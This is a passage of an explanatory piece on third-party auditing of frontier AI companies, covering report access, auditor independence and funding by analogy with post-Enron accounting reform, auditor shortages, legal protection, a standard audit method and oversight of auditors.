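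Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. A regulator with the full text could catch an auditor who approved an overly generous summary. The Illinois act lacks this safeguard because it gives the state only the redacted copy.

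Documents are not enough for an audit, and auditors mainly need to talk to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But an auditor who shares an office with the staff and goes for drinks with them on Fridays may find it hard to criticise them later. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold shows that an auditor can work closely with a company and still criticise it, at least in the first weeks.

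### Who pays, before and after Enron

Arthur Andersen had strong reasons to keep Enron happy. Enron chose and paid the firm, which earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. American accountants at the time largely supervised one another.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, if those companies are listed on American stock exchanges. It moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of the board, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The audited company still pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems.

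AI auditing today resembles accounting before Enron in several respects. Companies choose their evaluators, often under confidential contracts, and no public body inspects the evaluators' work. Testing frontier models is also expensive, which makes independence difficult even for evaluators that want it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for them. The tokens alone cost as much as Brundage and colleagues expect for some entire AAL-1 audits.

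In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but do not think this is enough. In accounting, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. This limit is hard to apply when there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get almost 17% of its income from each, so it would need other clients to stay below the limit.

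They prefer payment that does not come directly from the audited company, and at AAL-3 they require it. The Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a common pool, is a promising model. Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could assign the auditors. That body would have to stop the largest contributors from influencing its assignments, but such influence is easier to monitor than a private contract.

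### Finding enough auditors

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct shares in the audited company from leading the audit, but would let them help with narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their holdings. Chiodo wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, which would worsen the shortage.

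One solution is for several organisations to audit a company together. An accounting firm could examine how the company makes decisions, security specialists could try to break into its servers, and biologists could test what information a model can provide about dangerous viruses. A lead auditor would coordinate them and answer for the whole report, since otherwise each firm could blame another for a missed fault. University researchers could also train as auditors.

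Lawsuits could discourage even qualified firms from auditing AI developers. A developer whose share price fell after a critical audit might sue, and most evaluators have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. They warn against making this protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

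A standard method could make the work easier to teach. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built one with four parts:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects
- a scale for rating both the process and its results against good practice
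- a template for the final report, based on business accounting

The researchers tried the method on two real systems, an advance on Raji and colleagues, who illustrated internal audits with a fictional company. One system labelled business documents at a large private firm, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. In these early trials, the method worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they did not study whether the systems became safer afterwards. Neither system was a frontier model, so the trials show little about how well the method would work at a company as secretive and fast-moving as OpenAI.

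### Auditing the auditors

Rapid growth in auditing could attract incompetent auditors as well as good ones. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a body like the PCAOB, which could write standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do bad work. They would leave the audits mostly to private organisations, because governments find it hard to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. To keep the industry from controlling the body, a large share of its board would come from outside both AI companies and audit firms.

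Stan reports that California's SB 813 aims to certify independent verifiers by 2028. A certificate would show that an auditor had met certain requirements, but a body like the PCAOB would also have to examine finished audits.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat the work. If the two auditors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the method leaves too much to judgement or one of them has made a mistake. Repeating every audit would be wasteful, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second opinion at AAL-1 would cost at most about $600,000. The oversight body could choose a few audits at random each year, so that no auditor would know in advance whether its work would be checked.
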